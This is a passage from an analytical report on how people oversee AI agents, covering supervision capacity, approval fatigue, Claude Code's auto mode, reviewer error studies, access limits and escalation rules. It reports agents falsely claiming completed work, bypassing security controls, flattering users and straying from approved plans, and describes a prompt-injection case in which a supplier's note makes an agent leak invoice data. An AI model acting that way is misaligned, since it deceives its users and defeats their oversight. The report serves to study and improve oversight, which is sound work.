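This supports the idea that partial review can leave a net gain even when harms build up, but the gain in this example is tiny. The loss per action is 0.75 times as large with no review as with full review, and 0.73 times as large when a fifth of actions, the ideal share, are reviewed. The formula is also purely conceptual, and its actions are interchangeable. In practice, a delegator would probably gain much more by working out which fifth to review.

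### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers another way to measure the cost of oversight. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then spends getting it going again. The number of robots that one person can keep working, called fan-out, is:

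fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, its supervisor can attend to five others like it during those ten minutes, so the fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) is six. If an agent works alone for one minute and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is three.

Longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could increase it just by slowing the robot down. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might work alone for much longer, but its user could lose all of that time writing the instructions.

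The second example applies to the research leader who approves forty messages an hour at 30 seconds each. Approvals take 20 minutes of each hour and leave 40 free, but the free time comes one minute at a time, and few people can write a grant application like that. These interruptions support Baum and colleagues' objection to reviewing each action better than the total time does. If she approved the forty drafts together at the end of the hour, she would spend the same 20 minutes but have 40 uninterrupted ones, though her correspondents would wait longer.

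Real teams usually fall short of the formula. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's user studies in *Fan-out*, adding simulated robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. The supervisor may have trouble remembering what each robot is doing, or the task may not have enough separate work for more robots.

Misplaced trust also reduces the benefit of delegation, so calibrating trust saves time as well as preventing harm. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The two most common formulas for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, both overestimated it, and the error grew with the gap between the supervisor's estimate and the robot's ability. Suppose an agent can work alone for ten minutes and each check takes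 two minutes. If the supervisor returns after five minutes, fan-out drops from six to three and a half. If the supervisor returns after twenty, the agent may have been stuck for ten.

Programmers who run several AI agents at once report the same difficulties. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research, eight of whom typically ran three sessions at a time. Most had started running several agents to fill the time they spent waiting for one. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One who ran five or six at once was almost always answering questions or redirecting agents, and said "it really becomes like you're doing full-time coding again". Others found that an agent had been waiting on a question they hadn't seen. One participant found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing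 the tasks one after another.

Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and dashboard to make the sessions easier to follow, and tested it with 16 developers. Using it, participants completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised an average of one more agent. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard made it easier to see which agent needed attention, but the developers still had to work out whether that agent's code was right.

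### Whether there is enough review to go round

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, starts from the other end, with a quality standard that the finished work has to meet. If the agent gets a share *s* of its outputs right, and a reviewer looks at a share *r* and corrects a share *d* of the errors among them, then:

delivered quality = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *d* × *r*

If an agent is right a share *s* of the time and a reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, reaching a quality of *q* requires reviewing a share (*q* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) × *d*) of the outputs. In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the target is 80%, so the reviewer has to check at least 85% of the outputs. If the reviewer caught only half the errors, the required share would be 111%, so even checking every output would not reach the target. With the original reviewer,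 an agent that is right 75% of the time needs review of only 31% of its outputs.

A delegator needs both the value-of-a-check formula and Azevedo's model. Even if the formula shows that every check is worth doing, the delegator might not have time for enough of them. Azevedo's model classes each output only as right or wrong, so it counts a clumsy greeting and a leaked manuscript as one error each.

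Azevedo also calculates that supervised delegation gives the best return on tasks the agent gets right about 75% of the time. This is consistent with the simpler formula, in which a check is worth more the more often the agent fails, because when an agent fails most of the time, the reviewer ends up redoing most of the work and it would be better not to delegate. When the agent nearly always succeeds, the reviewer has few errors to find. A peak between these extremes makes sense, but the 75% figure depends on Azevedo's mathematical choices, including an assumption that costs rise with the square of the amount of supervised work.

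The model also includes a counterpart to neglect time called autonomy time, which is how long a system can run before its quality drifts below the standard. It equals the safety margin divided by the rate of drift. Azevedo tested the model mainly on simulations built from its own assumptions, and even there it overestimated autonomy time by about 20%. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for setting a timetable.

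A delegator who doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds before anyone corrects its work can credit the agent with other people's corrections, as when a leader credits her agent with emails she rewrote. Azevedo calls this problem masking. In one simulation, a policy that relied on corrected results gave the agent 36% too much authority.

### Fewer interruptions in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for most individual and team subscribers from approval prompts to auto mode, in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), written for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who adopted auto mode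 produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to accept).

Output increased far less than uninterrupted work did. If the whole 25% came from removing the prompts, the time spent on each pull request fell by a fifth. People using auto mode still have to decide what they want, explain it and judge the result. Under the fan-out formula, a person who gives an agent 30 seconds of attention each time could supervise 19 agents instead of three if each worked alone for nine minutes rather than one. But Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode, about as many as the people whom Long and colleagues interviewed.

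Even the 25% may overstate the effect. These customers chose auto mode, so they may already have been heavier or more skilled users, or may have had tasks that suit long unattended runs. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their value. Each one usually needs a colleague's review, so some of the time the author saves may become extra work for the reviewer. A trial that randomly assigned people to auto mode and counted reviewers' hours would give a better estimate.

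Some users still think certain checks are worth making. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and "how catastrophic that would be". His reasoning is much the same as in the formula for a single check. However, Vorwerck's interviews are with satisfied customers and appear on Anthropic's own site, so they don't show how often people make this judgement well.

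### Whether control makes the work worse

The calculations so far assume that the agent does equally good work however tightly the delegator controls it. This may not be true of human workers. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the formal right to decide from real authority, which is actual control over decisions and depends on who has the information. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, but the boss loses some control. A secretary whose employer overrules half her decisions has little reason to find out which visitors matter. An employer who is too busy to interfere may get more initiative from her.

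Control may also reduce effort by causing offence. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) ran an experiment in which one player could impose a minimum level of performance before the other chose how much to do. Most of the controlled players did less, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Many of the players who could impose it seem to have expected something like this. In an earlier version, *Distrust* (2004), Falk and Kosfeld report that most of these players chose not to impose a minimum.

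The size of this effect is doubtful. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the low and medium levels of control with 364 people. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones and mainly showed small hidden costs. An employer should probably expect a little resentment from some workers rather than a general collapse in effort.

Both mechanisms depend on a worker who chooses how hard to try. An AI agent doesn't need to protect its pride, and it gains nothing by reducing its effort when the delegator is likely to overrule it. A research leader can therefore check her email agent as often as she likes without insulting it, but she can still make its work worse in other ways. If it has to ask before searching old correspondence, it may write a reply without checking what she promised last year. If it has to wait for approval, a meeting slot may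 be gone by the time she looks. She may also change a draft that was already right, as some participants did with the plan for setting an alarm.

Oversight can also frustrate and tire staff when their employer controls how they use their agents. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro hated "babysitting approval prompts", and Anthropic says that approval fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards turning off permission checks entirely. An employer that requires approval for every action could therefore end up with less control than one that requires it for only a few.

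## Do people catch the mistakes that oversight is meant to catch?

People usually notice when an agent's work visibly breaks. They miss many mistakes that look like ordinary work, and they seem to miss more as they review more harmless requests. In a large experiment with a programming agent, only about one reviewer in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command. People did much better in studies where bad requests were common and the prompts explained what each action would do.

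### Operators who only watch

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. By the early 1980s, many industrial plants ran under automatic control while an operator watched for faults and took over when one occurred. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that only someone who still ran the plant by hand could do this job well.

People miss faults partly because faults are rare. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators won't watch for that if the alarms have worked for years. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving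 a prompt requires even less thought, since it takes only one keystroke.

Operators also lose skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, and has to take over when the plant is malfunctioning and the work is harder than usual.

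Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to step in suddenly can't.

Programmers who use agents describe a similar loss of context. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. One wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, in code an agent had written, and spent quite a bit of time figuring out how the code worked. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, perhaps because they handed over small tasks that finished quickly. Reviewing the code afterwards was slow, and when an agent fixed one problem, some felt they had to reread everything in case it had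 changed something else. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Bainbridge also objected that a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check the computer. This objection applies to a novice programmer who approves commands they couldn't have written. It applies less to the research leader, who knows more than her email agent about her students and which manuscripts are confidential.

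### Complacency when people have other work

People usually delegate a task because they have something else to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments and found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

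They also reviewed automation bias, in which people rely on a decision aid instead of checking for themselves. They may overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or do something wrong because the aid recommended it. Training and instructions did not prevent this, and it affected teams as well as individuals. A notice to double-check an agent's work is therefore unlikely to achieve much, and adding a second reviewer may help less than expected.

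Checking less can be a good use of time, provided the person starts checking again when the work changes or gets worse. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the system had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But several said they had recognised a lapse only after something went obviously wrong, as when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

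### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people catch a bad request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's actions. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

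Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. At forty messages an hour, the research leader would answer her fiftieth prompt after 75 minutes.

Even the 5% refusal rate may overstate how well testers spotted the dangerous command late in a session. In everyday use, people refuse 3% of all Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. The two groups are different, but these testers refused a dangerous command hardly more often than ordinary users refuse any command.

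People usually call this decline approval fatigue, though tiredness may not be the whole cause. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has also learned that the next one is probably harmless. By the rule of three, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% of commands are dangerous. A break would help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't change what they have learned. Part of the decline could also come from differences between the reviewers who saw early prompts and those who saw late ones. If people who clicked fastest saw the most prompts, the late group would have contained a larger share of careless reviewers from the start. This is hard to rule out because Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

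The testers also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have affected them. Some may have assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment, which would make approving this one fairly reasonable. People would probably look harder at a command that could delete a month of their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look routine.

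Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how reliable any individual is. Everyone might catch about one in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them while the rest catch none. In the second case, an employer could solve much of the problem by choosing the right reviewers.

Anthropic published the result to support auto mode, which did far better on the same commands (see a later section), so an independent replication would be useful. The 13.6% is best treated as a rough estimate for reviewers who have little to lose and see a long run of harmless prompts. People who care about the work could do considerably better.

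### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click by reflex. The planted command is good evidence of this, but the approval rate is weak evidence because it depends mostly on how many requests deserve approval.

Two reviewers might each answer 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for actions that should not go ahead. One refuses exactly those 30, while the other refuses 30 at random and catches about one of the bad requests. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad. A planted command is more informative than millions of ordinary approvals because it is already known to be bad.

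When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so people are willing to refuse an agent. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and because a plan describes what they wanted in words they can judge. But plans may also need changing more often than single commands do, and rejecting one can be a way of asking for a better version. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that plans get more attention, but it doesn't measure how much more.

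Paying attention to the plan also helps only if the agent follows it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of users' complaints, found that 11.5% of the failures people described were departures from the expected course, such as an approved plan. The developers who assumed that an agent had done what its plan said would not have noticed these departures.

Many people avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some time bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the computer). As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some of these commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it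 do almost anything.

Bypassing the checks isn't always reckless, since the agent may be working on a disposable copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval, nicknamed YOLO ("you only live once"), contributed to 80 of them. That is 28%, not far above the share of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks off. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different users, but the reports alone don't show that people who bypass the prompts have more accidents than people who click through them.

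*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. They therefore don't show that people have come to trust the agent, which makes it even less clear why experienced users turn on auto-approval more often.

### Mistakes that leave no sign

Reviewers can check an agent's work and still miss its mistakes. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes it contained a defect the checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others produced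 evidence of the defect but misread it.

The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart activity as well as their results. They concluded that feeling vigilant and looking busy are both poor guides to whether someone is evaluating the work. An employer who counted clicks or minutes spent on review could easily reward people who found no mistakes.

Mittal and colleagues found some evidence that users expect most silent failures to be more than trivial. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to identify 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and checked a sample by hand. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, including ignoring an instruction, running on without progress, exposing private information and reporting work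 that the agent hadn't done. In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files but had missed one.

They then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios. Each user rated five kinds of failure for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds, failures that users rated as more severe tended to be rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). For example, bypassing a security control had the highest average severity rating, 4.24 out of 5, and was among the failures that users expected to be hard to notice.

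These are opinions about imagined cases, and nobody measured how many such failures people catch. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Some may also have judged a failure to be serious because it was hidden, which would produce the same correlation even if hidden failures did no more damage than visible ones. The pattern is still plausible, because users can see an agent's flattery in its replies, while an agent that gets around a security control may leave nothing on the screen.

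People's memories can also make an agent's record look better than it was. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only about half gave a specific example that fitted. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. More people said they had experienced the more noticeable kinds of failure. That could be because those failures happen more often, but people can only report failures they have noticed.

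All this weakens the trust that a delegator can draw from an apparently clean record. The earlier formula for the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/(*d* × *n*), used a single detection rate, *d*, for every kind of failure. If the research leader catches nine in ten clumsy greetings but only one in ten messages that share confidential work with someone who seems entitled to it, then 300 apparently clean messages support very different conclusions:

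| Kind of failure | Share she catches | Upper bound on the rate after 300 clean messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy greeting | 90% | about 1.1% |
| Confidential work shared | 10% | about 10% |

She would have good evidence that her agent is polite, but very little that it is discreet. More clean messages would narrow both bounds, but she would need nine times as many to learn as much about the leaks as she already knows about the greetings. If she caught none of the leaks, she could learn nothing about how often they happen from clean messages, however many she read.

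### Whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that users could become less able to oversee agents the longer they do it. They say developers focus on what the agent does and leave the user to keep up with long, fast-moving records, approve each step and foresee its consequences. The user gets tired and approves without reading. Over months, the user also gets less practice at the underlying task and so becomes worse at recognising errors, while a beginner who starts out with an agent may never learn the skill.

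Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the agents themselves could make the problem worse. Developers often train AI systems on signs of human approval. If tired reviewers accept whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and reviewers would scrutinise those summaries even less. The paper presents this as a potential feedback loop, which could arise without any developer intending it.

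The evidence is better for a decline within a single session, which fits Anthropic's experiment, than for a lasting loss of ability. For the lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early studies such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The slogan is also slightly misleading about the cause. People lose skill because they no longer do the task, so someone who delegated everything and reviewed nothing would presumably lose it at least as fast.

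Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, and think that employers and developers should combine several.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Monitoring the reviewer | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches |
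| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Job design | Nobody reviews work that they would gain from approving |

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the detection rate directly. They might also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests more common. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the number of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should reduce that problem. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

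Training people by telling them to be sceptical is of doubtful value, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Practising the task itself is more promising, at least for preventing loss of skill. In 1983, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. For the research leader, practising would mean answering some of her email herself, which would use up part of the time the agent saves.

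Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That is a fair reason not to wait for people to adapt, but it doesn't show that they will fail to. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Those with experience may have learned what to look for, but people who had missed such a failure would have said they had never experienced it.

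### A better account of what needs approval

Perhaps reviewers do badly because the prompts give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 31 of its 290 incident reports involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Even a reviewer who reads the whole prompt carefully cannot tell whether the script is safe to run.

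Some harmful actions look innocent even when the approval prompt describes them accurately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the request breaks the user's rule because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

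Hossain and colleagues tested four displays for such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 per display. Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one listed them in order of time and the other stated the combined effect of the action and linked it to the evidence.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
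|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information by consequence helps further. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the consequence display and the full log could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several connected steps, the consequence display was no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

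People without technical training can also do fairly well when they understand the request. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry read plain-language prompts and approved or refused each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command.

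Some of the remaining approvals weren't really mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. But their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were protected. Yan also tested two other ways of handling permissions, and people reported feeling highly in control under all three, even though one let through considerably more unrequested actions.

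Better prompts can't explain the whole difference between these studies and Anthropic's, because the testers' command was clearly dangerous as written. The other participants also had good reason to stay suspicious, since they made only 12 or 18 decisions and a third or more of the requests were bad. The research leader, by contrast, might see one bad draft in a thousand. To find out how much a better prompt would help her, researchers would have to hide a single bad action among a hundred or more well-explained ones, which neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan did.

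Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays are part of the solution, but point out that explanations can also mislead people or increase misplaced trust. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that their redesigned record of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

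Reading a fuller prompt also takes longer. At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, forty decisions would take 11 minutes with the short description and 22 minutes with the consequence display. The research leader would spend less extra time if she saw the consequence display only for messages that contain an attachment or refuse a student.

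## How can people keep control without watching every step?

People can keep much of their control by setting limits on an agent before it starts, having it ask about doubtful cases while it works, and checking samples of its work or undoing it afterwards. Each method replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones, so the delegator has to get those right. The methods also miss different mistakes, so a delegator will usually need more than one.

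### Limits on what the agent can reach

People can limit an agent's access once, and the limit then applies to every action the agent takes. If the email agent can't open unpublished manuscripts, the research leader doesn't have to check whether it is sending them to people.

Tomašev and colleagues propose two ways of granting access. An agent can have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and do little harm if they go wrong. For high-stakes tasks, it should get permission only when needed, only for that task, and in some cases only after a person agrees. Permissions can also be limited to particular operations, so an agent can read a calendar but not delete anything from it. An agent that passes part of its task to another agent should hand over only the access that part requires.

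Such limits also help against outsiders. Someone could email the research leader text that tricks her agent into misusing its legitimate permissions, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. But such an email can't make the agent leak a manuscript it has no access to.

Spending limits work in a similar way, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of each transaction for agents that have not yet earned much trust. But an agent that may spend up to $100 at a time can still spend $3,000 in thirty purchases, so the delegator also needs to cap the total.

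A running total would have helped with the manuscript too. If the agent could send any one document to at most two outsiders without asking, the third request would have gone to the research leader, and two people would have had the manuscript instead of half a dozen. Limits like this can stop harm that builds up across many actions that each look reasonable.

Access limits don't prevent harm from permitted actions. An agent with permission to refuse a salesman can use the same permission to refuse a student. It's also easy to overlook a route to the material being protected. The leader's mailbox probably contains old messages with the manuscript attached, so blocking the folder where she keeps it would achieve little. With a strict block, a co-author who needs the latest version has to wait for her. She no longer has to trust the agent's judgement about manuscripts, but she has to trust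 the software that enforces the block and her own list of places to block.

### Written rules and the reasons behind them

Some of what the research leader cares about can't be written as a permission setting. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda", an explicit statement of the terms on which she delegates. The agent works within these terms, and she later checks its work against them. The agenda has four kinds of content, shown here with examples for the email agent.

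| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aims come first | Save the leader time, but put supervising students first |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may decline interviews but may not share unpublished work |
| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students often have to ask at short notice |
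| Escalation triggers | When the agent must refer a decision to her | A third refusal to a student in one week |

Baum and colleagues want the agenda to give reasons, because a closed list of rules can't cover every exception. For instance, the agent may normally turn down journalists who write unprompted, but this permission shouldn't extend to a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. An agent that knows why the leader turns journalists down has some chance of recognizing the exception.

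But weighing reasons takes judgement, so the leader again has to trust the agent's judgement. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues (2025), in which language models did well on tidy moral examples but struggled to pick out what mattered from a lot of irrelevant detail. A real inbox is full of such detail. Newer models may well do better, but it still makes sense to use fixed limits for the few mistakes the leader can't accept, and reasons for everything else.

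She can draw much of the agenda from her roles as a supervisor, a colleague and an employee of a university with its own confidentiality policy. These roles can conflict. If a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, she has to decide which comes first. She could test a draft on simulated messages before using it on real ones.

She will still leave things out, so Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which she writes the agenda, lets the agent work, inspects the results and revises the agenda. When she saw the refusals to students, she would realize that she had never written down one of her priorities. This takes less attention than approving every message, but the agent may make at least one round of mistakes before she learns what was missing.

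Baum and colleagues also identify four points at which the arrangement can fail. The table applies them to the manuscript.

| Failure | What happens | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention unpublished work | The research leader |
| Translation | She forbids sharing it, but the software turns this into a block on files with "draft" in the name | The provider |
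| Compliance | The agent has the right rule and sends the manuscript anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The records show the manuscript going out, but she doesn't read them | The research leader, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

The distinction is useful because the failures need different fixes. A missing rule can be added to the agenda, but a longer agenda won't help if the agent is ignoring a rule it already has.

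### Approving a plan instead of each action

For a job with a clear beginning and end, the delegator can approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. If the research leader asks her agent to organise a workshop, it might propose inviting twelve speakers, booking a room for the date that suits most of them, and sending the programme a week ahead. She reads one page instead of approving perhaps fifty messages. Plan approval is less useful for her daily mail, because the agent can't plan replies to messages that haven't arrived.

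Seeing an agent's plan can help users monitor the agent, but products differ in how much control they give users over the plan, and some give none. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a user in the role of collaborator edits the plan directly, while a consultant asks for changes and the agent rewrites it. An approver only sees the plan, and the agent starts without waiting for comments. The same is true for an observer, except that the agent also changes the plan as it works.

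Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The agent may depart from the plan by mistake or because it has to. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fixed plan is not enough for long or uncertain tasks. The room may become unavailable, a speaker may drop out, or the leader may change her mind about the date, and an agent that stuck to the plan anyway would do worse than one that adapted.

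She could therefore approve the plan along with the changes the agent may make without asking. For example, it could swap one room for another of the same size, but would have to check with her before changing the date or going over budget. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar division for failures. The agent can try another way if the failed step's effects are reversible, but should stop or ask a person to decide if the step is important and irreversible.

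The delegator still has to trust that the agent will recognise when it has left the plan. She also has to judge plans well, but people in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted most of the flawed ones.

### When an agent should ask

Escalation puts part of the work of oversight on the agent, which has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), gave a rule for this decision. The agent estimates the probability *p* that the user wants a certain action, then compares the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing:

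expected value = *p* × value if the user wants the action + (1 − *p*) × value if the user doesn't

The system chooses the option with the highest value. Horvitz built this rule into LookOut, a Microsoft system that read each email its user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked if the user wanted one, or did nothing.

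Suppose someone proposes a meeting and the email agent has to decide whether to accept. Accepting saves the research leader two minutes if she wants the meeting, but if she doesn't, she loses ten minutes getting out of it. Answering a question takes her half a minute, so asking first saves her a minute and a half when she wants the meeting, and she loses half a minute when she doesn't. If the agent does nothing, she deals with the message herself and saves no time.

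| Probability that she wants the meeting | Accept | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.8 minutes | −0.3 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 90% | +0.8 | +1.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 98% | +1.8 | +1.5 | 0 | Accept |

With these values, the agent should do nothing when it is less than 25% sure, ask when it is between 25% and 95% sure, and act when it is more than 95% sure. Even at 90% it should ask, because a mistake is much worse than a question.

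The upper threshold has a simple form in this example. The agent should act without asking only if:

chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake < cost of the question

If a mistake would waste 100 minutes instead of ten, the agent would have to be 99.5% sure. This rule is nearly the same as the earlier formula for whether a check is worth making, but it assumes the leader always answers correctly. If she agrees to everything by reflex, asking her wastes her time without preventing any mistakes.

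How much a question disrupts someone also depends on when the agent asks it. If the leader is absorbed in a grant application and an interruption sets her back three minutes, asking is never worthwhile in this example. The agent should accept the meeting if it is at least 83% sure and otherwise leave the message for her. It could also save its questions for later. Horvitz found that people reading longer messages took longer to be ready for help, and LookOut timed its offers accordingly.

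Sometimes an agent can avoid the question by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The email agent could similarly hold a slot in the calendar without replying.

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. If it is 98% sure in cases where it is right 90% of the time, it will accept meetings it should have asked about. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models tend to be overconfident, though the studies they cite cover older models. A worse problem is that the agent may not recognize that it should ask. It sent the manuscript to people who seemed entitled to it, so it may have been sure each time. An escalation trigger that covers every request for unpublished work would have caught those messages, because it doesn't depend on how sure the agent is.

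### What Claude Code's questions show

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic took the increase in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

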